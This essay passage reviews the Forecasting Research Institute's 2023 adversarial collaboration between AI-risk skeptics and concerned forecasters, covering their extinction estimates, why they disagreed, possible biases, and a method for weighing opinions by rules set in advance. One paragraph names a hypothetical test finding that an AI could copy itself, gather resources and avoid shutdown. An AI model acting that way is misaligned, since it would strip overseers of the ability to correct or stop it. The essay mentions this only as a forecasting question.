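If bias or misunderstanding were keeping the two sides apart, long and careful discussion might bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tried this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

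They recruited 22 people, eleven skeptical and eleven concerned. The skeptics were nine superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and two experts. All eleven had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in an earlier tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

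For eight weeks the participants wrote forecasts, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy. (This leaves out some kinds of AI catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of control that most people survive.)

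| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The two medians moved by similar amounts in terms of odds. The skeptics' odds rose by a factor of 1.2, and the concerned group's fell by a factor of 1.33. The concerned group's change looks much larger in percentage points, at five points compared with 0.02 for the skeptics.

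Not all of this came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover, which didn't count toward the estimate. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one changed an estimate to correct a typo.

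### What kept them apart

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that the two groups had misunderstood each other, because each could summarize most of the other's best arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the first point on the concerned group's list, that survival requires many things to go right. This omission matters because the estimated risk can change greatly if survival, rather than catastrophe, is treated as the outcome that requires a chain of steps.

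The groups also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring them closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to shrink a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. This is partly because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of later raising it to 1 percent. A 10 percent chance of a 1 percent estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1 percent.

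The skeptics and the concerned participants mostly agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically important fields of thought, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. But the skeptics' median estimate of the year AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the death of half the population, at 30 percent and the concerned group put it at 40 percent, though the skeptics expected it much later.

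The two groups' forecasts began from different starting points. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps, while the skeptics wanted evidence of dangerous behavior in real systems.

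Many of the skeptics weren't complacent. One said a 1 percent risk was high, and another thought governments should respond to a 1 percent chance of most people dying as they would to a 25 percent chance. A critic who accused these two of not caring would fail to explain why they think a catastrophe is unlikely.

### What the disagreement is evidence of

Both groups of forecasters could have been rational and still disagreed, because they started with different probabilities. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they start with the same probabilities, and each knows the other's current estimate and that the other is rational. To move from 0.12 percent to 20 percent, a skeptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Evidence ten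 times as likely would be impressive, but it would raise her estimate to just over 1 percent.

The institute also deliberately filled the groups with people who disagreed strongly and left out everyone in between, so the groups' failure to agree doesn't show that most people would fail.

Still, bias may have played some part. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, analyzed the larger tournament that preceded this project, in which four months of discussion also failed to move either side much. They suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. The extreme forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because someone who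 sincerely expects a disaster in 2060 would also make them. Overestimating others' worry is a clearer mistake, but it concerns other people's opinions rather than AI itself. And if both sides were looking for confirmation, that doesn't show which of them was right.

One commenter on the institute's summary thought the concerned group had more reason to be biased than the superforecasters. If the group is right, its members are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1 percent to 2 percent. This suspicion is reasonable, but it needs the same support as any other diagnosis. The commenter allowed that superforecasters might have some bias too, and one possible source is attachment to the methods that earned them their reputation.

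Their forecasting records don't settle the question either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) checked 38 of the tournament's questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. But across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk. The AI results alone give some reason to trust the experts more on how fast AI will improve. That is of limited help here, because the skeptics of 2023 already expected very capable AI this century.

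A more recent survey counts against the idea that superforecasters are generally optimistic about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62 percent, and the public 35 percent. If superforecasters were generally optimistic, that should have lowered their estimate here too.

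Researchers on other subjects also tend to keep their theories after working with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of participants reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Participants were describing their own open-mindedness, so the true rate of change may be lower.

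### Rules before names

Ballantyne suggests borrowing a practice from universities, where a dean with a personal interest in a decision lets someone else make it. Another useful practice is for researchers to agree on a test before they see the results. A team including Shauna Bowes did this in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025). Researchers with competing theories about whether people's politics affect how well they respond to evidence jointly planned two studies, with 6,181 participants in all, and registered their plans in advance.

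The programmer and her brother could do something similar. Before they name anyone, they write down what would make them trust a person's opinion about AI less, how much less, what evidence they would need that it applied to that person, and what could offset it. If having friends who all agree counts against a believer, it has to count against a skeptic too. Money is a little harder to treat the same way, because owning shares in an AI company gives someone a motive to call its products safe, but not obviously a motive to say they might kill everyone. If the brother thinks such warnings raise the share price, he should write that down too, along with his evidence.

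Both sides should make a separate list about the AI systems that leaves out anyone's psychology and gives the test results that would raise or lower each side's estimate, and by how much.

Then they give the neighbor their rules and a description of each person whose opinion they want to consider, with the opinion crossed out. He decides how much weight each person deserves, and they look at what those people believe only after he has finished. If the programmer finds that he has given full weight to somebody who thinks she is being ridiculous, she can't add another rule.
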